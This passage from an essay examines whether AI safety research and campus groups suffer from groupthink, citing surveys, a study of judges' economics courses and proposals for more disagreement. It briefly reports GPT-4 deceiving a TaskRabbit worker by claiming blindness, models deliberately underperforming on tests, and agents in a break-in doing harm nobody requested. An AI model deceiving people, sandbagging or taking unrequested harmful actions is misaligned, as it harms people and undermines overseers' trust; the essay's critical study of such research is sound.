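A shared outlook could also affect how researchers interpret their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected impressive examples like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. Some of them had raised the animals like children and badly wanted the experiments to succeed. The psychologist Herb Terrace shared their enthusiasm and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Funders abandoned the research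 after he published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, which often rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and describe models as if they had human intentions. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who retell it usually leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of models that deliberately did badly on tests, the researchers had trained or instructed them to do so, so the result might show only that models follow instructions.

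Summerfield and colleagues connect these weaknesses to the field's social ties. A small, overlapping set of people wrote most of the studies, and they belonged to a "tight-knit community" that had already argued that superintelligence could arrive soon. This is a good reason to check their work, but not evidence that their friendships caused the errors. The paper does not compare the studies with outsiders' research on the same question. Unreviewed papers are common throughout machine learning, so haste may explain some of the problems just as well as groupthink.

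They also accept that the comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable and chimpanzees were not. All 12 authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, so this criticism also came from inside the field. After the Hugging Face break-in a year later, researchers no longer needed invented scenarios to show that AI systems will sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for. The break-in makes the worry much harder to dismiss as the product of one social circle, though it does not prove that the agents were scheming in the paper's sense.

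### Shared evidence

People may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. If so, people with no ties to the field should reach similar conclusions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half of those who answered one question put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more, and the average answer was 16.2%. Most AI researchers do not work on safety, so concern extends beyond the people whom effective altruist donors support.

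However, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the results would overstate researchers' concern.

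If shared evidence shapes insiders' views more than social pressure does, an event like the Hugging Face break-in should move insiders and outsiders in the same direction, and reassuring results should make insiders less worried. If social pressure matters more, insiders should react strongly to bad news and explain away good news. Nobody seems to have tracked the same people long enough to tell which pattern holds.

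### Do courses change students' minds?

No published survey appears to ask students the same questions about AI risk before and after a campus course. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, an account of a summer programme in machine learning and safety, includes a survey of its graduates, but only at the end. Before the programme, 90% of the students had already had some contact with EA or AI safety, and 66% had read a book about AI safety. A simple survey might therefore mislead, because a course like this may do more to confirm its students' existing opinions than to create new ones.

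Researchers would also need to measure how far apart students' views are, not just the average. Suppose two students put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 50% before a course. The average would rise from 30% to 50% whether they finished at 45% and 55% or at 20% and 80%, but the course would have brought their views closer together in the first case and moved them further apart in the second.

The closest available survey covers a single talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the views of people who came to hear Soares discuss his book at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event, estimating the chance that AI would cause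 human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 points |

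Newcomers changed their answers considerably after the hour-long event and became more confident in them. The result for experts is based on two people. Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how much they knew about the subject, but afterwards those who knew less tended to give higher estimates, so the groups did not become more alike. Opinions did converge on whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, with the share who strongly agreed rising from 73% to 85%.

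This is weak evidence about campus courses. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates, everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares repeated their questions immediately after the talk, so their results don't show whether the change lasted. One of them also gave the talk. They acknowledge that some people may have given the answers they thought were expected.

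They also cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, in which about 40% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A national poll the year before found that 70% of American voters agreed. Harvard has had an AI safety group since at least 2022, but the group had not created a consensus on campus, though it may have created one among its members.

### The economics course for judges

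American law offers better evidence that a donor-funded course can change how people think. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran two-week courses from 1976 to 1998, funded by corporations and pro-business foundations. It paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied how attending affected the judges' decisions.

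Ash and colleagues followed each judge who attended and compared the change after the course with changes among colleagues who attended in other years. Comparing attendees with judges who never attended would have been misleading, because the two groups already differed. The institute admitted judges first come, first served and was often oversubscribed, so the year a judge got a place was partly a matter of luck. Courts generally assign cases at random, so judges were unlikely to have ruled differently merely because they received different cases.

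In the October 2024 version of the study, appeal court judges used more economic language after the course, although this effect faded. They also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that regulate labour and the environment. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison sentence. One of the lecturers, Milton Friedman, wanted to legalise drugs, and the increase for drug crimes was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

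Two findings weaken the result for regulation. In several versions of the analysis, judges had begun to vote against the agencies more often before they took the course, so some may have signed up because their views were already changing. The effect also disappeared when Ash and colleagues stopped adjusting for some courts and years having many more cases. The design can detect only changes in the first few years, and it does not show how judges who never attended would have responded.

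Even with these limits, the study makes it hard to argue that a short course is too minor to matter. The judges were experienced professionals with jobs for life, and the course taught mainstream economics, sometimes with liberal lecturers. George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberals had to lecture on subjects far outside their own fields. The organisers could therefore claim balance while the conservatives made their case more forcefully.

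The effect on students could be smaller or larger than the effect on judges. It could be smaller because many student courses select people who are already interested, so their opinions have less room to change. It could be larger because students have had less time to form their own views, and some hope for jobs from the people who chose their readings, whereas judges could not expect the institute to employ them. Judges also went back to courts full of colleagues who had not taken the course, while a student who joins the core of a campus group spends more time with people who have.

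A course that changes people's minds can also broaden their thinking. Econlib's *Ideas Have Consequences*, a commentary by someone who had attended a parallel programme at the same centre, welcomes the study as support for breaking down barriers between disciplines. Judges learned a second way to think about cases they had approached only as lawyers. An AI safety course does something similar for a computer science student who has never considered the social effects of the technology. The course becomes narrowing if the student then meets no third way of thinking, which could easily happen to someone who read only Ngo's core list.

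### Ways to get more disagreement

Student groups could start by assigning someone to disagree, as Princeton does in its paper debates. Princeton's students must join two debates and may present only once, but they can still avoid being the critic by defending a paper in one debate and presenting or defending another in the next. Requiring everyone to be the critic at least once would be an easy improvement.

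But an assigned critic who privately agrees with the speaker may miss the best objections. Kestin collected counterarguments from colleagues before he questioned Soares, and the newcomers who changed their views still all moved in the same direction. That might be because Soares had the better arguments, but he was also the only person there defending his own position. The Manne courses had a similar weakness, because they included liberal economists but not on the subjects they knew best. A student group would learn more by inviting someone who actually thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated and letting that person choose the reading.

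Professors can supply some of this expertise, but involving them does not guarantee different opinions. The guests from outside OpenAI whom boazbarak listed for his Harvard course came from other AI companies and from safety nonprofits such as METR, which are part of the field students already read about. Students' demand for supervisors has also pushed some academics towards mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer. A sociologist, a lawyer or an expert on aviation accidents would probably add more variety than another computer scientist.

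In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as safety research, including work on bias, privacy and the theft of artists' work. They argue that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference sessions for technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both groups. They also propose shared tests, which might check whether a model resists jailbreaks and treats different groups of people fairly. A student group that adopted the wider definition would cover more kinds of harm from the first week, but it could still never discuss whether catastrophic harms are likely.

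Other proposals would make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions, publishing plans before an experiment begins, and "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls for independent checks of important safety claims. Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an outside replication, audit or attempt to break its main result. The sample is tiny and Navaie assessed the papers alone. Still, student groups could help fill this gap by repeating published experiments, which is also good training. Barak already required applicants to his course to repeat one.

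More funders would make it less risky to annoy any one of them, a risk that *Doing EA Better* raised. The dozens of philanthropists who now plan to give to AI safety should help, but less so if they take advice from the same grantmakers, or if most of them made their fortunes at the same AI company. Transformer reports that American government agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. If they funded more of it, academic reviewers with no connection to effective altruism could decide who got the money.
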